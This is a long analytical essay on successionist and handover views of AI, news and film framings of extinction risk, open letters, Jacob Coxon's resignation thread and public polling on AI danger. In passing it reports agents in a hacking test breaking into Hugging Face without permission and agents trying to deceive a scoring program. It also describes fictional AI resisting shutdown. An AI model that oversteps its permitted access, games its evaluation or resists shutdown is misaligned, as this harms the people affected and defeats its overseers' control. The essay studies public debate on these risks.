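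Ball thinks this resignation is common. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him saying that people in the industry agree because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives his own views, he traces the intuition to the competition between companies that also drives gradual disempowerment.

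Shapiro doubts that replacement is inevitable, arguing that people want to survive and so nobody will invest in a replacement for humanity. But competition could lead to replacement even if investors only want companies that cost less to run. Shapiro considers the possibility that people might give way one compromise at a time, but says he isn't convinced.

In late 2026, people in the industry started calling the plan to let AI systems take charge "handoverism". It is milder than successionism because people survive and, with luck, the machines look after them. Some people who fear AI also accept handoverism. According to Torres, in *AI 2040*, a scenario co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, people willingly hand power to "virtuous" superintelligences. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak reject the idea, but he thinks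 the only better plan anyone has is not to build superintelligence.

That exception means the handover is inevitable only if superintelligence is. Believing that succession is inevitable may also help make it so, because engineers who are sure that nothing can stop it have little reason to try.

### Nobody has agreed to this

Kulveit objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could succeed only by force or trickery. Torres goes further, claiming that approximately all of the 8.3 billion people on Earth don't want superintelligent machines to take over. That claim is rhetorical and doesn't come from a survey, though successionists haven't asked people what they want either.

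The comparison with children is meant to make consent seem unnecessary, since parents don't vote on whether the next generation may grow up. But children don't usually need their parents to die before they can live in the world. Parents also control a two-year-old quite strictly, and give up that control as the child shows it can cope. If AI systems are like children, this is an argument for supervising them until they have earned some trust.

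Kulveit leaves open the possibility that a later generation, much wiser both individually and collectively, might decide after long reflection to hand over to something else. A handover that happened because companies were in a hurry would lack that reflection, and it could not be reversed.

The successor that arrives may also be nothing like the one successionists describe. Kulveit accuses them of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then using it to support the much bolder claim that the succession we are likely to get is good. Calling for a "worthy" successor implies that a successor could be unworthy. Commercial competition doesn't select for bliss or wisdom, and training has already produced agents that broke into Hugging Face for a test score.

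A machine might also persuade people that it is worthy of replacing humanity when it isn't. Kulveit gives the example of GPT-4o, some of whose personas got users to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights, though few people would want that model to run the world. Later systems will presumably be more persuasive, so people's admiration for an AI is poor evidence that it is worthy.

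### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit mainly asks why successionism might spread whether or not it is true. He starts with the discomfort of people who build AI. They know the arguments that it is dangerous, but they are making it more powerful and want to think of themselves as good. They may be sad that machines will make their talents obsolete. They also dread extinction, want to be on the winning side and have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better.

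A belief that relieves all this discomfort at once has a good chance of spreading. Successionism lets AI developers believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. It can also build on attitudes people already hold, such as disgust at human cruelty and respect for earlier fights against racism. Kulveit adds that AI systems can now spread such ideas themselves, since chatbots that claim to be conscious may get more attention from their users.

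One commenter on the post objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write almost the same essay about the fear of AI. This is a good objection, because people who warn of extinction also get to see themselves as heroes saving the world. Kulveit replied that he had partly similar concerns about the spread of belief in AI doom and had made notes on it.

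Kulveit's theory predicts that the discomfort, and so the pull of successionism, should be strongest among people close to the development of AGI. The guests at Faggella's symposium fit this prediction, but they also fit the simpler explanation that people who find machine minds wonderful are more likely to go to work on them. Even if Kulveit is right about why successionism appeals to people, a comforting belief can still be true. He says he is not trying to refute successionism in the main part of the essay, though he considers it false and dangerous.

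### Replaced by machines, or by altered people

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that the word "successionism" misleads because many people in Silicon Valley who reject replacement by independent machines still want humans to become something else, by enhancing their bodies, merging with AI or moving into computers. Reporters who write only about successionists may give the impression that everyone else in the industry wants to keep humanity as it is.

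| View | Who directs the future | What happens to biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Successionism | AI systems | They may die out, and this is acceptable |
| Transformation | Enhanced, merged or uploaded people | Supporters differ on whether any should remain |
| Handoverism | AI systems, for people's benefit | They live on without control |
| Human chauvinism | People | They live on and stay in charge |

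Torres is right that these views are different, though Samuel's report mentions several of them. One biologist at the symposium wanted people to merge with AI and then let AI direct its own evolution, and accepted that only a select group would make the transition. Musk has also moved between the categories. In Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he presents merging with machines as the way to overcome the threat from AI.

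Torres goes further and argues that transformation would also end in extinction, because unaltered humans would be useless to their superior descendants and would use up resources those descendants wanted. That could happen, but it depends on whether the descendants would care about ordinary people. If they had human parents and friends, they would have more reason to care than a machine built from scratch. But people who consider themselves superior have often mistreated those they look down on.

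The evidence about particular people is weaker. Torres cites Sam Altman, who has signed up to have his brain digitised, but a person can want a digital life without wanting everyone else gone. Torres also cites Dario Amodei, who has written that uploading might one day help humanity overcome its physical limits but carries risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out.

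The difference between transformation and succession depends on whether people survive uploading. If the bodily theory of identity is right, a programme to upload everyone would kill everyone and leave successors who remembered being them.

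## How the argument is told in news, fiction and campaigns

Most people encounter the argument in a headline, a film or a petition, which has room for only one or two of its steps. What they take from it depends partly on the frame, which is how a presentation defines the problem, who is responsible and what should be done. A frame can influence readers without containing anything false. For example, two newspapers can agree on how high a river rose, but if one calls the flood a natural disaster and the other calls it a planning failure, the first paper's readers are more likely to want to help the victims, and the second's to want officials to resign.

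The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues have proposed four narratives for news about AI: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks and balanced risks. The table applies them to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

| Narrative | Problem | Who is responsible | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Agents ignored their limits, and stronger ones could escape control for good | Companies racing towards superintelligence | Stop or slow the race |
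| Acceleration | A badly run test is giving useful technology a bad name | People who exploit the scare | Build faster, and use AI to defend networks |
| Immediate harms | One company's product broke into another company | OpenAI, through negligence | Liability, audits and fines |
| Balanced risks | There is real damage now and a warning about later | Everyone who left gaps in testing and oversight | Better safeguards while development continues |

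All four versions fit the facts that METR reported. The balanced one isn't more likely to be true just because it lies in the middle and sounds the most reasonable. Better safeguards may be far from enough if the existential version is right, and some of those safeguards are a waste of time if the accelerationists are right.

### What people in AI argue about

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) looked for frames in about 371,000 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They used software to group words with similar uses into topics. The words nearest to one Twitter topic, which they labelled "existential risk", were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out", so hopeful and fearful words were used in similar ways.

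The researchers also carried out 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Thirteen people took part both times. From all this material, Anthis and colleagues identified three debates:

- **Method:** whether AI comes from the top down, through rules that experts write, or from the bottom up, through learning from huge amounts of data. People who think abilities emerge from scale will find it easier to believe that a dangerous one could emerge unplanned.
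- **Mind:** whether AI is a tool or more like a coworker. One participant called the coworker idea "a marketing ploy". Another was sarcastic about inventing something more powerful than people and then enslaving it.
- **Morality:** whether to slow development down or speed it up.

A person's position in one debate doesn't determine their position in the others. A researcher at a leading AI company thought even a superintelligent system would probably have no overarching goal, because he saw it as a cacophony of ten million personalities. When discussing morality, participants tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, so the balanced narrative may be less common among people who build AI than in editorials.

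People can also drop the call for action when they repeat a warning. For example, Anthis and colleagues suggest that "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may become "superintelligence is coming", which appeals to investors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky, who wants AI development to stop, played a critical part in the decision to start the company. The study didn't measure how often warnings backfire like this. Its participants came from LinkedIn events and half of them lived in the United States, so they don't represent everyone who works on AI.

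### How often the news predicts extinction

Extinction seems to get much less attention in ordinary news coverage of AI than the most famous headlines suggest. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three major American dailies, found a mostly cautious tone and more attention to everyday uses and present effects than to speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or sellers. Overall, the findings count against the idea that the elite press mainly feeds hype, though they don't cover television or social media.

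A wider study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), found a similar pattern in 31,252 online articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used a language model to identify reports of harm and sort them by type of risk. Social, economic and environmental risks were the most common. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about people misusing AI, and left-leaning ones wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm.

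The categories, taken from a list compiled at MIT, make fears of a takeover hard to count because they put AI systems that pursue their own goals in the same domain as systems that malfunction. Another domain, risks from how people interact with computers, received less attention. It includes people's loss of agency, which is about as close as the list gets to gradual disempowerment. If that fear is well founded, the news covers it too little. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they had found, partly because of paywalls, and their sample ends well before the events of 2026.

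Public attention to the risk of extinction from AI comes and goes. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* remarked that people had moved on and were using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. By September the subject was widely discussed again. In *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, Garfinkle (2026) thought the message hadn't changed, but people were finally scared enough to believe it.

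### Species, child, bomb, god and tool

A comparison can persuade people of a conclusion without anyone stating the premises behind it. Calling AI a new species makes a contest with humans seem natural, and calling it a child that outgrows its parents makes resistance look like bad parenting. Both comparisons make replacement seem to happen by itself, although companies decide what to build and when to release it.

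The nuclear weapon is the favourite image of people who want governments to act on AI. It presents AI as a rare and terrible device that states should own, count and limit by treaty. But unlike a bomb, AI also translates letters and writes software, so companies have a commercial reason to put it in every office. A bomb also can't copy itself or choose its own target. The image can justify a race as well, because no country wants a rival to get the bomb first.

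Comparing superintelligence to a god suggests that intelligence has no limits, that resistance is pointless, and that the only possible outcomes are salvation or judgement. It also makes practical questions about electricity and spare parts seem petty. Actual systems can fall far short of this image. A salesman whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed described a bank whose engineers had tried to build what they called a "God bot". When he typed that his laptop was broken, the bot replied that it didn't understand and told him to phone the IT department.

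The reassuring image of AI is a tool. A hammer does nothing until somebody picks it up, so whoever holds it is responsible for the damage. The comparison rightly draws attention to owners and users, and it suits a program that sorts photographs, but it poorly describes agents that spent days trying to deceive a scoring program.

### What films add

In research published in 2019, Cave and Dihal studied about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, most of them Western, and described four hopes for intelligent machines, each of which can turn into a fear. People hope to live for ever but fear losing their humanity. They hope machines will free them from work but fear becoming obsolete. They hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will stop needing each other. And they hope for power over others but fear that the machines providing it will rise up. Whether a story is hopeful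 or frightening depends largely on whether people stay in control.

*The Terminator* (1984) is about the last of these fears. In the sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), the American military gives control of its weapons to a computer network called Skynet. When Skynet becomes self-aware, its frightened operators try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war to stop them. Its motive is close to that of Russell's robot, which can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. In the film, self-awareness triggers the conflict, but instrumental convergence doesn't require self-awareness. The plot is more sensible than the image people remember, a metal skeleton with red eyes, which suggests that the danger is a robot that hates us.

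In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people unconscious in a simulated world and use their bodies as a source of power. This gives the machines a reason to keep people alive, but it makes no physical sense, because people need more energy in food than their bodies could supply. The film illustrates disempowerment better than extinction, because almost everyone in it is alive and fairly comfortable but mistaken about who runs the world.

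Some newer films come closer to researchers' arguments. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a machine with no weapons escapes from a locked house by persuading a lonely young man to help it, then leaves him trapped there. The doll in *M3GAN* (2022) has the harmless goal of protecting a girl, but starts killing anyone who upsets her. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023), the villain is software, and governments that could destroy it would rather control it. In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), the machines surpass people, lose interest in them and leave.

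A film needs a fight that the hero can win in about two hours, so its superior machine usually makes a mistake or has a single weak point. Films therefore exaggerate how hostile a machine would have to be to threaten humanity and how easily one person could stop it. Few films show gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control to AI, perhaps because it has no villain or final battle.

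### Stories from Japan and China

Japan's best-known robot is a hero. In Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952, a scientist builds a robot to replace his dead son, then sells it to a circus because it doesn't grow. The robot goes on to defend both humans and robots. In *Doraemon*, another long-running series, a robot cat from the future looks after a hopeless schoolboy. The film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) ends with a cyborg merging with a program that claims to be alive, and presents this as a birth more than a defeat.

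Commentators often attribute this warmth to the Shinto belief that objects can have spirits. They may be right, but the contrast is easy to overstate. Tezuka also drew *Phoenix*, in which computers that govern rival cities quarrel and start a nuclear war, and America produced the loyal robots of *Star Wars*.

In one of the oldest Chinese stories about an artificial man, from the Daoist text *Liezi*, an inventor presents a singing and dancing figure to King Mu. The king is enraged when it winks at his concubines, and the terrified inventor takes it apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. The king's anger then turns to admiration. The figure offends him by behaving too much like a man, but no one in the story imagines that it might rule people.

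*The Wandering Earth* (2019) and its sequel distinguish between saving humanity and saving its civilisation. In the first film, a space station's computer decides that the Earth is lost and prepares to leave with frozen embryos and a record of human culture. In a scene after the sequel's credits, the computer concludes that the best way to preserve human civilisation is to destroy humanity. Successionists make a gentler version of this distinction when they say that the human spirit could outlive humans. In Hollywood films, the machines more often want to get rid of both humanity and its civilisation.

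### From a pause to a pace

Open letters present the argument to politicians, and their wording has changed with their signatories. In the pause letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked whether we should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but it also mentioned propaganda and lost jobs. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy describes them as experts, but anyone could sign online, and quite a few of them were not.

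Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another campaign group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It omitted the earlier letter's concerns about jobs and propaganda and its request for a pause. With no remedy to object to, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign the statement and continue their work, but its brevity also made it hard to act on.

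The superintelligence statement of October 2025, also from the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much firmer remedy. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. People who only wanted a better chatbot would not have had to give anything up. The accompanying text listed economic obsolescence and disempowerment before extinction. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, as well as Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

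*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, brought AI companies' own employees into the campaign. Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* reports that nearly 1,400 of them signed it, asking the American government to regulate AI and slow it down. Altman used the same verb that month when he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Pacing is easier for a company to accept than pausing or prohibiting, because it allows development to continue.

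### Jacob Coxon's seven posts

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. In seven posts, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His most widely spread claim was that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That claim is about what they believe and includes no probability, and the thread doesn't describe how everyone would die.

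The thread did offer remedies. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon was optimistic about agreements between American companies to pace development. He thought preventing a global race might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on improving models. He also asked researchers to consider refusing to keep their heads down.

Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* reports that he revised the thread several times with a friend, hoping it would go "a bit viral", and asked about ten people to share it. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's blog post, says the Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared. Within five days the first post had 169 million views, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, in which he made a similar complaint about safety.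 Kleine Zeitung later reported the view count as 171 million readers, but X counts a view each time the post appears on someone's screen, so fewer people than that read it.

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why Coxon's warning spread when so many others hadn't. The best answer comes from paddo, who points to the replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Two more Anthropic researchers called the account "broadly accurate". Companies had mostly stayed silent after earlier resignations.

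Hubinger's confirmation also changed the claim, adding a number and moving the deadline from about 2030 to about 2036. He wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" find one. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him accurately but then writes that Anthropic "is not on a path to finding one". This paraphrase omits "clearly" and so presents his doubt as an admission of failure.

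### What the headlines changed

News agencies, websites and local television then carried the story. Fortune published an Associated Press report as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Scripps News ran one from CNN. Ekonomist covered the story for Turkish readers in *Yapay zeka devinden istifa etti, uyardı*, and Brown (2026) covered it for a San Diego station's viewers in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The table compares their versions of the two claims.

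| Version | Who believes it | What AI could do | When, and how likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | The people building AI | Kill us all | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | Himself and colleagues | Kill all humans | Over 10% within the next decade |
| Fortune | Some people working on AI | Threaten human life | By the end of the decade |
| Ekonomist | People who develop AI models | Kill humanity | Within 10 years |
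| Brown | People in the AI industry | Exterminate humanity | Within the decade |
| Scripps News, on Hubinger | Hubinger | Kill all humans | Under 10% over the next decade |

The Associated Press's "some" is an improvement, since neither Coxon nor anyone else had surveyed the people building AI. But the same report quotes Senator Bernie Sanders saying that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger, which again attributes the view to the whole industry. "Exterminate" suggests an intention that neither Coxon nor Hubinger had mentioned. The worst mistake is in the last row. Hubinger had typed the symbol for "more than", and somebody evidently read it the wrong way round, so readers would have taken 10 per cent as the maximum of his estimate instead of the minimum.

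Headlines also shifted blame away from the companies. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* put Hubinger's number first and Coxon's charge against the companies second, with a joke comparing the odds to those of the New York Jets reaching the playoffs. The radio network NPR titled its interview with Coxon *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (Pierre, Detrow and Jarenwattananon, 2026). Coxon had accused two companies of acting irresponsibly, but a reader of that headline would blame the AI. His proposed remedies got the worst coverage. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do, though his sixth post had made suggestions.

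### Television, sceptics and the chief executive

Coxon added an important qualification to the thread when he told CNN that existing models posed no risk of extinction because they weren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) summarized this as not having to worry "yet". Hubinger also clarified that present models carried little risk.

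Coxon's dates became less clear with each interview. Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026) reports that he told NBC he expected models to become very dangerous in about a year, though it could take six months or two or three years. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. These forecasts concern danger and loss of control, which could come well before extinction, but a viewer who heard only one could easily miss the difference.

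He also described a mechanism, saying that people already connect ChatGPT to their lights and asking his audience to imagine connecting it to laboratory robots. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* leaves out those robots and goes almost directly from a lamp that refuses to turn on to weapons that could kill everyone. In the same interview, Coxon said that AI development didn't look very different from *The Terminator*. The comparison gave viewers a familiar picture, but it also evoked a robot that hates people. On Fox News he instead compared AI to nuclear weapons, which he said we know how to control, unlike AI.

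His main piece of evidence was also missing some context. He said OpenAI's agents had hacked another company "entirely of their own accord". The agents had chosen that target without permission, but OpenAI had put them in a hacking test.

Sceptics mostly discussed the person making the claim rather than the claim itself. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, blamed a billionaire campaign to profit from panic, and said Coxon had reportedly been at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. In other accounts, he joined in May or July. The headline on the Associated Press's report was wrong in the other direction, giving him three years "at the lab", which was his total at both companies. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. That is a reasonable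 objection to his forecasts, but the thread's central claim was about what his colleagues said in private, and someone can be a good witness to that without being an expert on extinction.

In October, Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, repeated the charge that such warnings are marketing, though Coxon had denied in the thread that this was a stunt. Replies on X that RadarOnline collected came closer to the acceleration narrative. One person asked whether he wanted China to gain the upper hand, and another refused to give up a "utopian paradise" over a small chance of failure. Anthropic's spokesperson gave the balanced version, telling CBS News that AI would bring "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks".

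On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. paddo objects that Amodei accepted Coxon's account of the problem but proposed the opposite response, because Amodei writes that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. This is too harsh, since Amodei took up the milder remedy, pacing agreements, which Coxon had himself welcomed. Amodei left out a ban, but Coxon had said only that one might prove necessary.

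He also left out Coxon's complaint that a private company shouldn't be making this gamble at all. As paddo reads the essay, Anthropic would keep setting its own pace while outside evaluators watched. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call, as did Elon Musk. Within a week, the companies Coxon had accused were leading the response to his warning. Governments were less receptive. Newsit's *Τζέικομπ Κόξον* reports that Donald Trump said the only safeguard America needed was a "strong and smart" president, while China dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering.

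## What the public believes and what changes its mind

Polls on whether AI endangers humanity differ mainly because the pollsters asked different questions. In polls taken in the three weeks after Jacob Coxon's posts, 63 per cent of Americans told Politico that AI could destroy humanity one day, and 73 per cent told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about human survival. In early June, only 27 per cent of voters had called extinction likely. Coxon's posts can't explain much of that gap, because in an October 2025 poll 53 per cent already thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity.

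### One fear, five questions

Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* covers the October 2025 poll, in which YouGov and Yahoo asked people to rate how likely several predictions were. The June figure comes from a poll for The Argument, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The London firm Public First ran Politico's poll online, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) lists the results for each answer. YouGov also ran the survey in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The last row of the table comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with the sample and dates from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

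| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025, US adults | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First, 13 to 15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
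| CBS News/YouGov, 16 to 18 September 2026, 2,051 adults | Whether they worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most do |
| Quinnipiac, 24 to 27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | How concerned they are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could answer these questions honestly and still seem to contradict herself. She would not call extinction likely, but she might call the risk moderate and be very concerned, because a 5 per cent chance of everyone dying is terrible. Quinnipiac's wording is also easy to agree with because it hedges the danger twice, with "could" and "potentially".

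The first two polls both asked what was likely, yet one result is about twice the other. Some people may take "destroy humanity" to mean ruining the way people live rather than extinction. The Argument also polled only registered voters. People given a list of dramatic predictions may also get into the habit of agreeing, which would push the numbers up. In the Yahoo poll, 60 per cent thought AI was likely to become advanced enough to help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change. In the same poll, 53 per cent thought it was likely to destroy humanity, so at least 13 per cent must have thought both outcomes likely.

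As reported, none of the five questions set a deadline, so someone who expects humanity to end in 300 years counts the same as someone who expects it by 2030. Rethink Priorities (2023) avoided this problem in April 2023 by asking 2,444 American adults separately about extinction within 10 years and within 50. It asked about worry in another question, since people can think something is probable without worrying about it, or worry about something they think is improbable.

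### How a moderate risk becomes a belief

Politico's figure of 63 per cent combines three answers, of which "moderate risk" was the most common. People who called the risk significant or almost certain made up 37 per cent. Both totals are accurate, but a reader who hears that 63 per cent say AI could destroy humanity will probably assume those people expect it to.

News outlets then mistook the total for one of its parts. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", although only 26 per cent had chosen that answer. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reported that 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 per cent of Donald Trump's called the risk medium. The Blaze's breakdown gives 29 and 27 per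 cent for that answer. The three answers together come to 72 and 61 per cent, so Cumhuriyet probably used the totals by mistake. These errors make the public sound calmer than it was, because they hide everyone who chose a stronger answer. The headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* makes the public sound more frightened than it was, because people who call a risk moderate haven't said they are afraid.

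The 17 per cent who called destruction almost certain would be about 45 million American adults. Some of them probably answered without much thought, as a few people do in any online survey.

The choice of answers matters just as much when pollsters ask about remedies. According to Cumhuriyet, Public First asked people to choose between pausing development, because AI was already good enough, and continuing, because advanced AI could bring important benefits. Pausing was chosen by 48 per cent and continuing by 31 per cent. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it. Evidently, many people who prefer a pause to continued development prefer something milder when a poll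 offers it.

The campaign group behind the 2023 pause letter found more support for a pause in its own survey. In the Future of Life Institute (2025) results, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third must have supported both, although development can't be paused and continue slowly at the same time. These respondents presumably wanted more caution, and their answers shouldn't be read as support for one particular law. Other pollsters have also found a general wish for caution. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, 64 per cent held that view.

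Even adding a middle option can change a poll's main result. When Gallup (2026) let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52 per cent chose that answer and 39 per cent said it does more harm. Quinnipiac asked about AI in people's daily lives without offering a middle option, and 53 per cent said it does more harm.

### More afraid of people than of machines

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose AI agents. In the CBS News poll, most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but an even larger majority worried about what people would do with it.

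This makes the 73 per cent a less useful measure of support for the argument that machines will replace us. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a disease is worried about human survival, but may not believe that machines would ever act against anyone. Her fear also calls for a different remedy, because an AI system that does exactly what its user asks would help a murderous user.

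The public seems to find losing control of AI more believable than extinction. In the Yahoo poll, 63 per cent thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, 10 points more than the share who thought it was likely to destroy humanity. Pollsters rarely ask about gradual disempowerment or about machines replacing humanity. The nearest question may be in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), where 64.4 per cent agreed that AI in science would make it too difficult to say what is human.

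People who describe their feelings about AI in their own words tend to mention more ordinary worries. For Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers about how they felt about AI, and analysts sorted the transcripts. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses, and misinformation and deepfakes.

### Agreeing with the pollster and caring about the issue

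Voters can tell a pollster in a few seconds that extinction is likely, without committing to anything, so The Argument's poll also asked them for their two most important issues. Six per cent named AI. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI.

If 27 per cent thought extinction likely and 25 per cent thought so without naming AI, about 2 per cent thought so and did name it. That means roughly 7 per cent of the people who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with between 5 and 6 per cent of everyone else. Rounding makes these numbers rough, but people who say AI will probably kill everyone seem barely more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue.

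The title of Jain's piece concludes that they don't care, which is unfair. AI has to compete with the cost of living, health care and every other issue for a place in a voter's top two, and voters who see no party with a plan for superintelligence may vote on an issue that a party can address. But believing that everyone will probably die should make a difference of more than one or two percentage points. Many people who say "likely" are probably expressing a general feeling about AI more than making a forecast.

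The same pattern appears outside America. The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity, so its low rank doesn't mean people were happy with it.

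People also keep using the technology they fear. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 67 per cent of American adults had used AI at least a few times in the past month. Even daily use evidently doesn't end the worry. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 48 per cent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans.

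Using AI while fearing it is less hypocritical than it looks. One person who gives up a chatbot loses its help with tasks such as writing letters, but doesn't affect whether a company builds superintelligence. Someone who worries about the climate may still drive to work for the same reason. Some people have to use AI for their jobs. Others can reasonably think that the present tool is harmless and a future one won't be, as Coxon himself told CNN. Using AI doesn't imply trusting it either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier release from March, found that 51 per cent used AI for research, but only 21 per cent trusted its information most or almost all of the time.

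### Wording against warnings

Critics have long complained that words like "thinks" and "decides" mislead the public about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to test whether such words affect people's views of AI, using answers from 815 Americans they recruited online between January and May 2026.

Each person answered questions about AI, read one of five packets of excerpts from three published articles, and then answered more questions. Four of the packets were neutral explanations. Two covered language models, and two covered the systems that recommend films on Netflix or products on Amazon. In each pair, one packet described the technology in human terms and the other avoided them. For example, one packet on language models said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions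 they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet, called Doomsday, warned of catastrophic risks and compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons.

The questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control, whether AI will replace workers such as doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Before and after reading, people also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot in their own words, so the researchers could see whether people picked up the language they had read.

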